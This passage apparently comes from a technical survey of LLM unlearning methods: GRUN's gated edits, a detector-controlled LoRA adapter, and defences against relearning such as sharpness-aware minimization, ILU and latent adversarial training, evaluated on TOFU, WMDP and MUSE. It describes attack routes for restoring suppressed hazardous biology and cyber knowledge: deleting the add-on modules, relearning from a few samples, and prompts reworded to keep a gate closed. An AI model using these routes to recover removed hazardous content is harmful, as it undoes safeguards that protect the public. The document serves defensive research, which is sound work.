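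If the representation is $h = (3, 1)$ and $R = (1, 0)$, the edit changes only the first entry of $h$. With $Wh + b = -2$, the edit is $(-5, 0)$ and the new representation is $(-2, 1)$.

### The gate

GRUN multiplies the edit by a gate value between 0 and 1:

$$h_{new} = h + g(h)\,\phi(h), \qquad g(h) = \sigma(v \cdot h + a)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, and $v$ and $a$ are trainable. This linear gate is used for Llama, while for Mistral a three-layer neural network replaces $v \cdot h + a$. The paper calls the final function a softmax, but a softmax over a single output always equals 1, and *SoK* describes it as a sigmoid.

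In the example above, the gate has this effect:

| Gate value | New representation |
|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) |
| 0.02 | (2.90, 1) |
| 0.99 | (−1.95, 1) |
| 1 | (−2, 1) |

With the gate at 0.99 the edit is almost complete, and at 0.02 the representation hardly moves. But the gate limits only the fraction of the edit that is applied, so a very large edit can still change the representation substantially when the gate is nearly closed. If the target value were −200, a gate at 0.02 would move the first entry from 3 to −1.06. The retain loss discourages this on retain data, but nothing prevents it on other prompts.

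The gate learns from labels. With $\hat{y} = 1$ for the forget set and $\hat{y} = 0$ for the retain set, its loss is the cross-entropy, averaged over the data and the edited layers:

$$L_G = -E\left[\hat{y} \log g(h) + (1 - \hat{y}) \log(1 - g(h))\right]$$

The gate loss $L_G$ is 0.69 when the gate outputs 0.5, whatever the label, and 0.01 when it outputs 0.99 on a forget-set prompt. The full objective is $L_u + L_G$, where $L_u$ is the unlearning loss of any base method.

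### Which token and which layers

GRUN edits only the representation of the prompt's last token, which usually summarises the whole input and strongly affects what follows. It does so in three layers: the last, the seventh from the end and the twelfth from the end. Later layers carry more of the text's meaning, which helps the gate tell prompts apart. Modules in neighbouring layers interfered with each other. When Ren and colleagues put them in the last two layers, ROUGE-L recall on the forget set rose to 0.4 for Llama with GradDiff.

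Of the three modules, the one after the last layer changes only the prediction of the answer's first word, because no later layer uses its edit. The two earlier edits also affect the rest of the answer, because every new token attends to the edited position in later layers.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Freeze the original model and insert the three modules.
2. Label the forget data 1 and the retain data 0.
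3. Run both kinds of data through the edited model and compute $L_u$ and $L_G$.
4. Update only the edits and the gates. Ren and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001.
5. Stop after a fixed number of epochs, which was 40 for NPO and IDK. With GradDiff, stop when the forget loss passes a threshold.
6. Deploy the original model with the modules attached.

### Size and training time

Llama 3.1 8B has representations with 4,096 entries, and Ren and colleagues used $r = 4$. Each module then contains:

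| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ | 4 × 4,096 | 16,384 |
| $W$ | 4 × 4,096 | 16,384 |
| $b$ | 4 | 4 |
| Linear gate | 4,096 + 1 | 4,097 |
| Total for one layer | | 36,869 |
| Total for three layers | | 110,607 |

That is 0.0014% of the model's 8 billion weights, or about 220 kilobytes at 16-bit precision. On Mistral the share is 0.045%, or roughly 3 million parameters, nearly all of them in the larger gates. The LoRA adapters that Ren and colleagues tested on Llama took up 0.13%.

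GRUN cut training time by 93% to over 99% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues attribute this to GRUN having fewer parameters to update and to its gradients travelling back only as far as the earliest module, whereas LoRA's pass through the whole network. These reasons probably don't explain the whole saving, because GRUN still has to run the forward pass, which by the usual estimate takes about a third of a training step. Much of the rest may come from avoiding the overhead of full fine-tuning, since the gradients and optimizer values for 8 billion weights don't fit on one of the A6000 GPUs used in the tests.

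### Results on TOFU

The table shows scores for each base method with and without GRUN. Forgetting is ROUGE-L recall on the forget set, and utility is the plain average of ROUGE-L recall on retained authors, real authors and world facts. Before unlearning, utility was 0.94 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral.

| Base method | Model and split | Forget ROUGE-L | Utility | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
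| GradDiff | Llama, 5% | 0.005 → 0.002 | 0.703 → 0.843 | 3.19 → 0.02 |
| GradDiff | Llama, 10% | 0.005 → 0.016 | 0.695 → 0.832 | 6.33 → 0.02 |
| GradDiff | Mistral, 5% | 0.004 → 0.000 | 0.568 → 0.660 | 3.01 → 0.06 |
| GradDiff | Mistral, 10% | 0.001 → 0.000 | 0.396 → 0.595 | 6.07 → 0.18 |
| NPO | Llama, 5% | 0.201 → 0.020 | 0.751 → 0.886 | 3.96 → 0.19 |
| NPO | Llama, 10% | 0.197 → 0.029 | 0.738 → 0.862 | 7.93 → 0.38 |
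| NPO | Mistral, 5% | 0.163 → 0.000 | 0.530 → 0.675 | 3.50 → 0.16 |
| NPO | Mistral, 10% | 0.127 → 0.000 | 0.542 → 0.637 | 6.99 → 0.34 |
| IDK | Llama, 5% | 0.023 → 0.021 | 0.672 → 0.905 | 1.65 → 0.08 |
| IDK | Llama, 10% | 0.023 → 0.023 | 0.547 → 0.865 | 3.33 → 0.18 |
| IDK | Mistral, 5% | 0.023 → 0.022 | 0.435 → 0.683 | 1.53 → 0.09 |
| IDK | Mistral, 10% | 0.023 → 0.040 | 0.489 → 0.605 | 3.07 → 0.20 |

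Utility rose in all 12 cases, by 0.09 to 0.32. The gain was largest with IDK on Llama, where plain training had made the model refuse far too often. With NPO, GRUN also reduced the forget score to a tenth or less of its former value in three of the four cases, and to about a seventh in the fourth.

These forget scores are lower than ideal, since a model that has never seen TOFU scores well above zero. A score of 0.000 means the reply shares almost nothing with a plausible answer. A low score is expected with IDK, because the model refuses. With GradDiff and NPO, it may mean the model is producing nonsense, which Turani and colleagues found when they re-tested GRUN. Ren and colleagues report neither forget quality nor a gibberish score.

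The baselines may also be weaker than necessary. Ren and colleagues took the baseline settings from earlier work and don't describe searching for better ones. Plain GradDiff had a forget score of 0.005, which is more forgetting than it needed, so different settings could have reduced the forgetting and preserved more utility. They describe early stopping only for the GRUN version of GradDiff, and early stopping alone can prevent damage.

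LoRA makes a closer comparison, since it too leaves the original weights frozen. This test also used Llama, and its scores for GRUN differ slightly from those above:

| Base method | Forget ROUGE-L, LoRA | Forget ROUGE-L, GRUN | Utility, LoRA | Utility, GRUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.375 | 0.000 | 0.623 | 0.840 |
| NPO | 0.255 | 0.020 | 0.886 | 0.896 |
| IDK | 0.054 | 0.021 | 0.782 | 0.915 |

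With NPO, GRUN's utility is only 0.01 higher than LoRA's, and the main difference is in forgetting. With the other two methods, GRUN is clearly better on both scores.

### Which questions gained

The gate was trained to close on data like the retained authors. The test questions may even appear in its training data, because Ren and colleagues use the rest of TOFU as retain data and don't mention holding any out. Real authors and world facts are a better test of whether the gate stays closed on new material. The table splits each gain in utility into these three parts.

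| Base method | Model and split | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Llama, 5% | +0.395 | −0.011 | +0.036 |
| GradDiff | Llama, 10% | +0.423 | −0.089 | +0.077 |
| GradDiff | Mistral, 5% | +0.214 | +0.125 | −0.062 |
| GradDiff | Mistral, 10% | +0.204 | +0.291 | +0.101 |
| NPO | Llama, 5% | +0.357 | +0.101 | −0.055 |
| NPO | Llama, 10% | +0.377 | +0.038 | −0.040 |
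| NPO | Mistral, 5% | +0.164 | +0.229 | +0.041 |
| NPO | Mistral, 10% | +0.051 | +0.155 | +0.079 |
| IDK | Llama, 5% | +0.402 | +0.255 | +0.041 |
| IDK | Llama, 10% | +0.322 | +0.526 | +0.105 |
| IDK | Mistral, 5% | +0.190 | +0.358 | +0.194 |
| IDK | Mistral, 10% | +0.058 | +0.285 | +0.003 |

For GradDiff on Llama, almost all of the gain is on retained authors, and the same is largely true of NPO on Llama. But in six of the eight rows that involve IDK or Mistral, real authors gained more than retained authors, so the gate carries over to questions it wasn't trained on. Averaged over the 12 rows, the gains are 0.26 for retained authors, 0.19 for real authors and 0.04 for world facts.

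Scores on questions about real authors probably rose so much because the baselines had lowered them badly. With plain IDK at 5%, Mistral scored only 0.122 on these questions, down from 0.515 before unlearning. The questions resemble those in the forget set, so a model that learns to refuse questions about invented authors easily refuses these too. Scores on world facts had fallen less, so there was less to recover.

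Comparing GRUN with the original model is a stricter test. GRUN freezes the model's weights, so a fully closed gate would reproduce the original answers exactly, and any loss on unrelated questions must come from the added modules. On world facts, Llama scored between 0.798 and 0.862 with GRUN, compared with 0.890 for the original. On real authors, it scored between 0.729 and 0.882, compared with 0.939. The edit therefore still harms unrelated answers, though in most cases less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

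A second measure, answer probability, seems to show no gain at all. Average utility by this measure rose in five cases, fell in six and stayed the same in one, never by more than 0.04. But the average is misleading here, as Llama with GradDiff on the 5% split shows:

| Answer probability | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.993 | 0.448 | 0.485 |
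| GradDiff | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.619 |
| GradDiff + GRUN | 0.874 | 0.432 | 0.446 |

Plain GradDiff has the higher average (0.605 compared with 0.584) because it raised two of the scores well above the original model's. GRUN's scores are closer to the original model's on all three sets, so GRUN did better if the aim is to leave other behaviour unchanged.

### Results on WMDP

To test GRUN on knowledge from pretraining, Ren and colleagues combined it with RMU and adjusted the strength of unlearning until general accuracy on MMLU was similar with and without GRUN. All figures are percentages, and random guessing gives 25%.

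| Model | Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Original | 69.6 | 41.8 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | RMU | 49.4 | 33.7 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | RMU + GRUN | 37.2 | 29.3 | 57.7 |
| Mistral | Original | 66.8 | 43.7 | 58.1 |
| Mistral | RMU | 25.6 | 25.2 | 52.9 |
| Mistral | RMU + GRUN | 29.3 | 27.8 | 53.5 |

On Llama, GRUN lowered the biology score by a further 12 points with almost no loss elsewhere, but left it 12 points above chance. On Mistral, plain RMU removed slightly more knowledge in both subjects, and GRUN's MMLU score was only 0.6 points higher. Since RMU alone reached chance on Mistral, its weak result on Llama may be partly due to its settings.

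MMLU scores fell by 3.4 points on Llama and 4.6 on Mistral. No original weight had changed, so the added modules must have altered the answers to some exam questions. MMLU includes sections on biology and computer security, and gates trained on hazardous texts in these fields could easily open on those questions. Scores by subject would show whether the loss is confined to those sections.

### What the gate contributes

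Ren and colleagues removed parts of GRUN to see what each one does. The edit alone preserved more utility than ordinary fine-tuning but forgot less. Adding a gate without its own loss improved forgetting, especially with NPO. The complete version did best on both forgetting and utility.

The gate outputs help explain this. Each cell gives the output for the forget set, then for the retain set, with 1 / 0 being ideal.

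| Base method | Gate loss | 12th layer from end | 7th layer from end | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | No | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.05 |
| NPO | No | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| IDK | No | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| GradDiff | Yes | 0.93 / 0.24 | 1.00 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.02 |
| NPO | Yes | 0.99 / 0.09 | 1.00 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.02 |
| IDK | Yes | 0.99 / 0.09 | 1.00 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.01 |

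Without the gate loss, the gate told the data apart only with GradDiff, although Ren and colleagues write that it can do so even without guidance. With NPO, every gate stayed open for all data. With IDK, two gates closed completely and the third stayed open, which in effect selected a layer rather than a kind of prompt. The gate loss is therefore essential for the gate to work as intended.

The NPO result is odd because adding the gate led to much better forgetting than the edit alone, even though a gate that is always open is the same as no gate. Ren and colleagues suspect that the gate changes the course of training. The retain loss starts low and has little room to fall, so the gate may open early in favour of forgetting. In the first 10 steps, the forget loss was indeed lower with the gate than with the edit alone.

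Even with the gate loss, the earliest gate outputs 0.09 to 0.24 on retain data, so some of the edit still reaches that data. The outputs in the table also appear to be averages. An average of 0.02 could mean that every retained question receives 2% of the edit, which is probably harmless, or that 2 questions in 100 receive all of it and lose their answers.

Anyone adding a gate can check for such faults as follows:

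1. Record the gate's output on each held-out prompt separately, including prompts close to the forget set, such as questions about real authors.
2. Compare next-token predictions with the original model's on ordinary prompts. With frozen weights, every difference is leakage.
3. Join a forget-set question to an ordinary one, in both orders. One gate value at the last token has to serve the whole prompt, so an open gate may spoil the ordinary answer, just as in the ascent-trained models. Ren and colleagues report no such test of GRUN itself.
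4. Train a version without the gate, and a LoRA adapter, to the same level of forgetting.
5. Give the base method the same rule for stopping early.
6. Score the replies to forget-set questions for gibberish.

### Several deletion requests

Repeated fine-tuning adds new damage with each request. GRUN instead trains a separate set of modules for each one and adds up their edits:

$$h_{new} = h + c \sum_{j=1}^{M} g_j(h)\,\phi_j(h)$$

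$M$ is the number of requests so far, and the coefficient $c$ shrinks as $M$ grows. Ren and colleagues simulated six requests, each to forget 5% of TOFU. Forgetting remained effective with both GRUN and the baselines, but GRUN retained much more utility after several requests. Storage is not an obstacle, since six sets of modules for Llama total about 660,000 parameters.

The coefficient is needed because leaks add up. If six gates each have a value of 0.02 on an ordinary prompt, and their edits point the same way, the prompt receives 12% of an edit. Setting $c = 0.5$ reduces this to 6%, but a prompt from the forget set, which should open only one gate, then gets only half of its intended edit. As the number of requests grows, it becomes harder to find a value of $c$ that limits the leaks and still leaves the intended edit strong enough.

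Ren and colleagues choose $c$ by testing forgetting and utility, and consider this reasonable because the developer has the forget data. That may be true for hazardous text, but a company that has to delete someone's personal data can't keep a copy to retune $c$ when the next request arrives.

### Paraphrased questions and compressed models

A gate is only useful if it also recognises reworded questions. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the forget-set questions, and separately compressed the models by quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision. ROUGE-L recall on the forget set stayed low in every case:

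| Base method with GRUN | Paraphrased, Llama | Paraphrased, Mistral | Quantized, Llama | Quantized, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| NPO | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.000 |
| IDK | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.034 |

These are mild tests. A paraphrase keeps the author's name and the fact requested, and the tests did not include a search for prompts that keep the gate closed. An attacker might try another language, a misspelt name or a long unrelated text after the question, since the gate reads only the last token. The results also share the weakness of ROUGE, because a model trained with IDK may refuse to answer and still give the true answer a substantial probability. On the 5% split without any attack, that probability under IDK with GRUN was still 0.26 on Llama and 0.57 on Mistral, compared with 0.53 on Mistral under plain IDK.

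### The content stays in the weights

The main objection to GRUN is that it leaves the original weights untouched, so everything the model knew is still there. Anyone who has the files can delete the added modules and recover the original model exactly, without further training or clever prompts. The developer can't hide the edit by merging it into the weights, as with an ordinary LoRA adapter, because the gate's output varies with the prompt. Ren and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's limitations that GRUN doesn't achieve true unlearning.

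Ren and colleagues' own study suggests that GradDiff and NPO mostly suppress content rather than erase it. GRUN arguably does openly what they do by accident, and with less damage, but its suppression is easier for an attacker to undo. Content suppressed by changes throughout the weights takes some effort to recover, whereas GRUN's changes sit in a separate 220-kilobyte file that an attacker can remove without effort.

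The gate may create a privacy problem. It is a classifier for the forget set, so someone with the modules could run a list of names through them and see which ones open the gate. If the forget set consists of people who asked for deletion, this could reveal who they are.

Whether suppression is enough depends on who controls the model and why the data must be removed. *SoK* argues that it may suffice in commercial use, as long as the model no longer reproduces the content in expected use. A company that serves a model only through its own interface can keep GRUN's modules in place, so GRUN is a reasonable way for it to stop a chatbot from giving hazardous instructions or reciting a copyrighted book. Because the weights are frozen, the company can also withdraw a faulty edit without any loss. Turani and colleagues likewise recommend their own gated edit for models whose weights stay closed.

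GRUN isn't suited to a model whose weights will be public, and it offers little protection if the weights are stolen. It is also a poor way to meet a legal demand for erasure, since attaching a module to unchanged weights can't guarantee that the data is gone.

### A detector outside the model

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, control a LoRA adapter in a similar way. The adapter learns to give refusals or random labels in response to forget data, and a detector decides how much of it to apply. If $W_0$ is one of the model's frozen weight matrices and $AB$ the adapter's change to it, the output is

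$$h' = W_0 h + w(x)\,ABh$$

where $w(x)$ is a weight for the prompt $x$. GRUN's gate reads the model's own representations and learns from forget and retain data together. This detector is a separate language model, RoBERTa-large, and it trains on forget data alone. It learns what forget-set prompts look like and treats everything else as foreign, so the method needs no retain data at all.

The detector first measures how far a prompt lies from the forget data. Let $p$ be the share of the fitted distribution of forget-set distances that lies below this value, and $p'$ the share below its mirror image on the other side of the distribution's centre. The formula for the weight then reduces to

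$$w(x) = \sigma\left(10\,(1 - |p - p'|)\right)$$

A prompt at the centre has $p = p' = 0.5$ and a weight of almost exactly 1. A prompt far away has $p = 1$ and $p' = 0$, which gives $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. As printed, the formula never goes below one half, so the adapter would still be applied at half strength to an unrelated prompt. This contradicts the results and the stated aim of switching the adapter off for such prompts, so the code probably differs from the printed formula.

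To handle successive unlearning requests, Gao and colleagues keep one adapter and add a penalty that makes each new request use directions perpendicular to those of the previous one. Each request gets its own detector, and the method applies the largest of the detectors' weights. They also store the detector's scores for the forget data because they assume the data will no longer be available. This approach suits deletion requests better than GRUN's retuning does.

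The detector-controlled adapter was tested on Llama-2-7B, with TOFU's 1%, 5% and 10% splits as three successive unlearning requests. After the third, accuracy on the forget data had fallen from 85.3% to 15.5%, while accuracy slipped only from 89.0% to 88.8% on real authors and from 86.3% to 86.1% on world facts. GradDiff with SOUL's second-order optimizer lowered accuracy on the forget data almost as much, to 17.4%, but its accuracy on real authors fell to 77.0%, even though it had retain data. The adapter forgot much less on another task, sorting users' requests by intent, where accuracy on the forget data was still 40.6% after three unlearning requests.

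The adapter has about 20 million trainable parameters, nearly 200 times as many as GRUN on Llama, and the method adds 5.6% to the computation for each answer. It did very little harm to performance on unrelated questions, but the two papers use different models and scores, so their results can't be ranked directly. There is less evidence for it as an enhancement framework than for GRUN, because Gao and colleagues train the adapter only towards refusals or random labels and don't combine it with losses such as NPO or RMU. Like GRUN, it is open to the objection that removing it restores the original model.

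## Making the forgetting survive later changes to the model

Users often fine-tune a released model for their own tasks or store it at lower precision to save memory. Either change can bring back content that the model had stopped producing. Most base methods use low learning rates and a retain loss, which keep the unlearned weights close to the original ones. The frameworks below try to prevent the content from returning when the weights change again.

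### What a relearning test measures

In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the unlearned model by a fixed amount and then repeat the forgetting test. The training data may be a few samples from the forget set or unrelated data, such as maths problems. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, used NPO to remove biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, which lowered its WMDP score to 26%. One epoch on 60 forget-set samples raised the score to 63%, about its level before unlearning. So few samples can't have taught the model all of that knowledge, and most of it must still have been in the weights.

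A low score after relearning is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the content did not return after a certain number of samples and steps at a certain learning rate. More training or different data might still restore it. If the content were gone, the unlearned model should relearn it no faster than a model that had never been trained on it. Dorna and colleagues could make that comparison on TOFU, but Zephyr-7B has no counterpart trained without the hazardous material. A damaged model may also score low because it learns everything slowly, so a good test checks that it can still learn a new task.

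Unlearning that survives a realistic amount of fine-tuning is still useful to a company whose customers adapt its model for ordinary purposes. But it doesn't prove that the data is gone, as a legal demand for erasure may require, and someone willing to train for longer may still recover the data.

### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Fan and colleagues treat relearning as a small, hostile change $\delta$ to the weights. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which researchers originally developed to help models generalise, minimises the loss at the worst point within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights. Applied to the forget loss, this gives

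$$\min_\theta \left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_r(\theta)\right]$$

A rise in $L_f$ means that the model remembers more, so the inner maximum is the most damaging change of that size. For small changes, $L_f(\theta + \delta)$ is about $L_f(\theta) + \delta \cdot g_f$. The inner product is largest when $\delta$ points along the forget gradient and has the full length $\rho$:

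$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{g_f}{\|g_f\|}$$

Putting $\delta^*$ back into the approximation turns the inner problem into an ordinary loss with a penalty on the length of the gradient:

$$L_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|g_f\|$$

The gradient of this expression is $g_f + \rho H_f e$, where $e = g_f/\|g_f\|$ is the direction of the forget gradient and $H_f$ is the Hessian of the forget loss. The second term depends on curvature because $H_f e$ is the rate at which the forget gradient changes along $e$. The method does not need to compute $H_f$, since the ordinary forget gradient at the shifted weights $\theta + \delta^*$ is approximately $g_f + \rho H_f e$.

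Each training step therefore goes as follows:

1. Compute $g_f$ on a forget batch.
2. Shift the weights by $\delta^*$ and compute the forget gradient again.
3. Return to the unshifted weights and compute the retain gradient.
4. Update the weights with the forget gradient from step 2 plus $\lambda$ times the retain gradient.

SAM can favour a flat minimum even when ordinary training would favour a sharper one with lower loss. Moving a distance $\rho$ from a minimum with curvature $c$ raises the loss by $\frac{1}{2}c\rho^2$. With $\rho = 0.1$, the increase is 0.005 if the curvature is 1 and 0.05 if it is 10. If the sharp minimum's loss were 0.02 lower than the flat one's, its worst nearby loss would still be 0.03 above the flat minimum's own loss, compared with 0.005 for the flat one.

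This gives no guarantee against actual relearning, which moves the weights much further. Fan and colleagues set $\rho$, the radius of the weight changes SAM trains against, to 0.01 for the whole network. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the first AdamW step moves each weight by about 0.00001. Over 7 billion weights, that adds up to a distance of about 0.8, or 80 times $\rho$. Any protection beyond $\rho$ depends on the loss staying flat further out, which we can only check by experiment.

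### Other ways to smooth the loss

Fan and colleagues compared SAM with four other ways of smoothing.

| Method | What replaces the plain forget loss |
|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | The average of $L_f(\theta + \delta)$ over random Gaussian changes $\delta$ |
| Gradient penalty | $L_f(\theta) + \rho\|g_f\|$ |
| Curvature regularization | $L_f(\theta) + \gamma\|g_f(\theta + \mu e) - g_f(\theta)\|$, with a small step $\mu$ |
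| Weight averaging | The loss stays the same, and the final weights are an average of several checkpoints |

Randomized smoothing penalises curvature equally in all directions. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$ per weight, the average loss near a minimum rises by $\frac{1}{2}\sigma^2$ times the sum of the curvatures. SAM concentrates on the direction in which the forget loss rises fastest. The gradient penalty uses the approximation derived above directly as a loss. Curvature regularization penalises the change in the gradient over a short step. For weight averaging, Fan and colleagues averaged checkpoints taken every five steps from step 100 of 125 onwards.

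The next table shows accuracy on WMDP biology after relearning from forget-set samples, averaged over five random trials, where lower is better. The paper reports 1 minus accuracy, converted here to accuracy percentages. The MMLU column gives general accuracy before relearning, which was about 58% for the original model.

| Method | MMLU | Before relearning | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, 3 epochs |
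|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO + SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 41 |
| NPO + randomized smoothing | 41 | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| NPO + curvature regularization | 43 | 25 | 38 | 56 | 57 | 48 |
| NPO + gradient penalty | 45 | 27 | 39 | 56 | 57 | 57 |
| NPO + weight averaging | 46 | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 57 |

All five methods helped, and SAM did best or tied for best in every relearning test. But its advantage shrank as the number of samples grew. After 60 samples, the model had regained about three quarters of what it had lost. Weight averaging did nearly as well as SAM after 20 samples in one epoch and needs no extra gradients, so it is a good low-compute baseline.

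SAM also worked with two other base methods:

| Method | MMLU | Before relearning | 20 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 43 | 27 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| GradDiff + SAM | 46 | 28 | 35 | 56 | 47 |
| RMU | 57 | 34 | 61 | 64 | 64 |
| RMU + SAM | 57 | 34 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

RMU gained only 3 to 5 points. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because RMU updates only layers 5 to 7, whereas relearning can change the whole network. Their results support this, since SAM gave more protection when they shifted layers 1 to 7 than when they shifted only the three trained layers. The direction of the shift may matter too. With GA, $\delta^*$ points in the same direction as ordinary training on the forget set. With RMU, it points away from the random target, and relearning may go in a different direction.

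On MUSE, SAM hardly changed utility, but it gave only modest protection against relearning. Relearning on the news data raised NPO's verbatim score from 0 to 56.6 without SAM and to 51.5 with it, compared with 58.3 for the original model. On the Harry Potter books, the scores after relearning were 67.5 without SAM and 58.4 with it, compared with 99.6 originally. Raising $\rho$ to 0.1 lowered the books score to 53.0 but cut the score on retained knowledge from 35.5 to 23.9. With $\rho = 0.001$, the books score was 70.9, slightly worse than without SAM.

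SAM and randomized smoothing also kept NPO's WMDP score from rising under adversarial prompts. One published answer from the SAM model to such a prompt reads "n n n n n", so some of this resistance may come from the model writing nonsense on the topic. Scoring the answers for gibberish would help settle this.

Fan and colleagues give no running times. SAM computes two forget gradients and one retain gradient per step, instead of one of each, so with batches of equal size it should take about 50% more computation. Randomized smoothing used three random changes per step.

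*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to models that describe images, to make them unlearn a habit of mentioning objects that aren't there. After relearning on 140 samples, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that contained such an object rose from 41.8% to 48.9% with the existing method EFUF, but only from 34.4% to 34.6% with the sharpness-aware version. On a second model, mPLUG-Owl-7B, the share with the sharpness-aware version rose from 37.3% to 45.8%, still well below EFUF's 59.1%. These results independently support the idea, though suppressing a habit may be easier than removing facts.

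Other approaches to the same problem change the update itself, such as RepSelect's filter and the simpler optimizers in *Downgrade to Upgrade*.

### Making unlearning invariant to fine-tuning

SAM protects against changes in the direction of the forget gradient. A customer who fine-tunes a model on maths problems has no such aim, yet can still undo the unlearning. Invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, adds a penalty computed on an ordinary fine-tuning dataset $D$:

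$$L(\theta) + \lambda_{inv}\left(\frac{\partial L_D(w \cdot \theta)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

$L$ is the complete loss of any base method, including its retain term. $L_D$ is the ordinary training loss on $D$, and $w \cdot \theta$ means that a single number $w$ multiplies the model's output scores before they become probabilities. Since $w$ is fixed at 1, it never changes the model. The penalty only tests whether changing $w$ slightly would lower the loss on $D$.

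For one prediction, the derivative is the average of the scores, weighted by their probabilities, minus the score of the correct token. If there are only two possible tokens, and the correct one scores 2 and the other 0, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The derivative is then 0.88 × 2 − 2 = −0.24, so scaling the scores up would lower the loss, and the penalty is 0.06.

The penalty comes from invariant risk minimization, a method for finding a model that is optimal in several training environments at once. Here, each fine-tuning task is an environment. If the unlearned model is already at a stationary point for a task, fine-tuning on that task should change it less. But the penalty measures the gradient for only one scaling factor, while fine-tuning can change billions of weights, so the gradient for those weights can be large even when the penalty is small.

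ILU needs only one dataset unrelated to the forget set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and found that adding two more datasets gave no further protection. Using the forget set itself worked less well, probably because the penalty then rewards fitting the text that the base method is meant to make the model forget. If the weight $\lambda_{inv}$ is too small, it gives no protection, and if it is too large, it weakens forgetting.

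They then fine-tuned the unlearned Zephyr-7B on six tasks until its accuracy on each levelled off. The table leaves out GSM8K and averages the other five, which ILU had not used in training. These are news classification, film-review sentiment, commonsense reasoning, inference between sentences and paraphrase detection.

| Method | MMLU | WMDP biology before fine-tuning | WMDP biology after fine-tuning, five unseen tasks |
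|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.2 | 64 | 63 |
| RMU | 57.5 | 32 | 58 |
| RMU + ILU | 57.6 | 32 | 35 |
| NPO | 56.7 | 48 | 53 |
| NPO + ILU | 55.5 | 44 | 43 |

With RMU, ILU prevented nearly all of the recovery. The model learned the new tasks about as well as it did without ILU (82.3% average accuracy, compared with 82.4%), so general damage can't explain the result. The figures after fine-tuning are averages over three points in the run, so they may understate how much had returned by the end. NPO made the model forget much less here than in Fan and colleagues' experiments, but it also preserved far more general ability.

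The weight changes help to explain the difference. Learning a new task partly reversed the NPO model's unlearning update, with a cosine of −0.41 between the two changes. With ILU, the cosine was 0.09, so the new task barely affected the unlearning update.

On MUSE's news data, fine-tuning for commonsense reasoning raised NPO's verbatim score from 2.5 to 57.3. With ILU it stayed at 0, which is lower than necessary, since a model retrained without the articles scores 20.8. After the same fine-tuning, ILU scored 48.7 on questions about the forgotten articles, below plain NPO's 65.0 but above the retrained model's 33.1, so some of the knowledge remained.

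ILU was less effective than SAM when the relearning data came from the forget set. After relearning on 60 samples, the WMDP score was 46% for RMU with ILU, 40% for RMU with SAM and 64% for RMU alone. Fan and colleagues had reported 60% for RMU with SAM on the same model and benchmark, also after 60 samples. The two results for RMU with SAM differ widely even though the research groups overlap and the tests appear to be the same, so researchers should report the exact learning rate and number of steps with any claim of robustness.

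Wang, Zhang and colleagues also measured how long each method took on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. NPO took 15 minutes, and NPO with ILU took 118 minutes. Tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR), a method that simulates whole fine-tuning runs during training, took over five days. After fine-tuning, the average WMDP score was 30% for both ILU and TAR, and 39% for plain NPO.

### Training against perturbed internal states

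An earlier framework applied the worst-case idea to the model's internal representations. Latent adversarial unlearning (LAU), from Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, defends against prompts that draw out forgotten content. Searching through all possible prompts is slow, but every prompt acts through the vectors inside the network. LAU therefore adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the representation $h(x)$ at one layer:

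$$\min_\theta\; E_f \max_{\|\delta\| \le \kappa} L_f(\theta;\, h(x) + \delta) + \lambda L_r(\theta)$$

The inner step searches for the vector that best restores the forgotten answer, and the outer step trains the model not to give that answer even when the vector is applied. Yuan and colleagues applied the vector at layer 4 and used six inner steps. Early layers worked better than late ones, and even a random vector helped.

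They added LAU to GA and NPO, each with and without a retain loss, and tested the models on RWKU, the benchmark about famous people. Each cell shows the score on the forgotten person (lower is better), followed by the score on related knowledge.

| Base method | Llama-3-8B | + LAU | Llama-3.1-8B | + LAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 68.4 / 79.8 | 57.2 / 74.0 | 52.4 / 41.4 | 30.2 / 24.3 |
| GradDiff | 68.8 / 81.4 | 62.6 / 79.7 | 56.3 / 56.9 | 42.0 / 57.6 |
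| NPO | 40.3 / 75.1 | 15.5 / 63.3 | 38.3 / 66.7 | 18.7 / 58.6 |
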